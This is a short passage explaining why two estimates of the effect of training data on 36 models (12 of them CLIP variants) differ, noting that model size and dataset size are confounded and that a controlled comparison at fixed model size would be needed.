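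They defend both figures, because in practice nobody trains a huge model on a small dataset. The larger figure describes what tends to accompany more data, while the smaller one estimates the effect of more data on a model of fixed size. Retraining all 36 models with new seeds would not remove this difference, because the large models would still have the large datasets. The 36 models are also not independent, since 12 are versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. To measure the effect of data directly, researchers would have to train models of the same size on different amounts of data.
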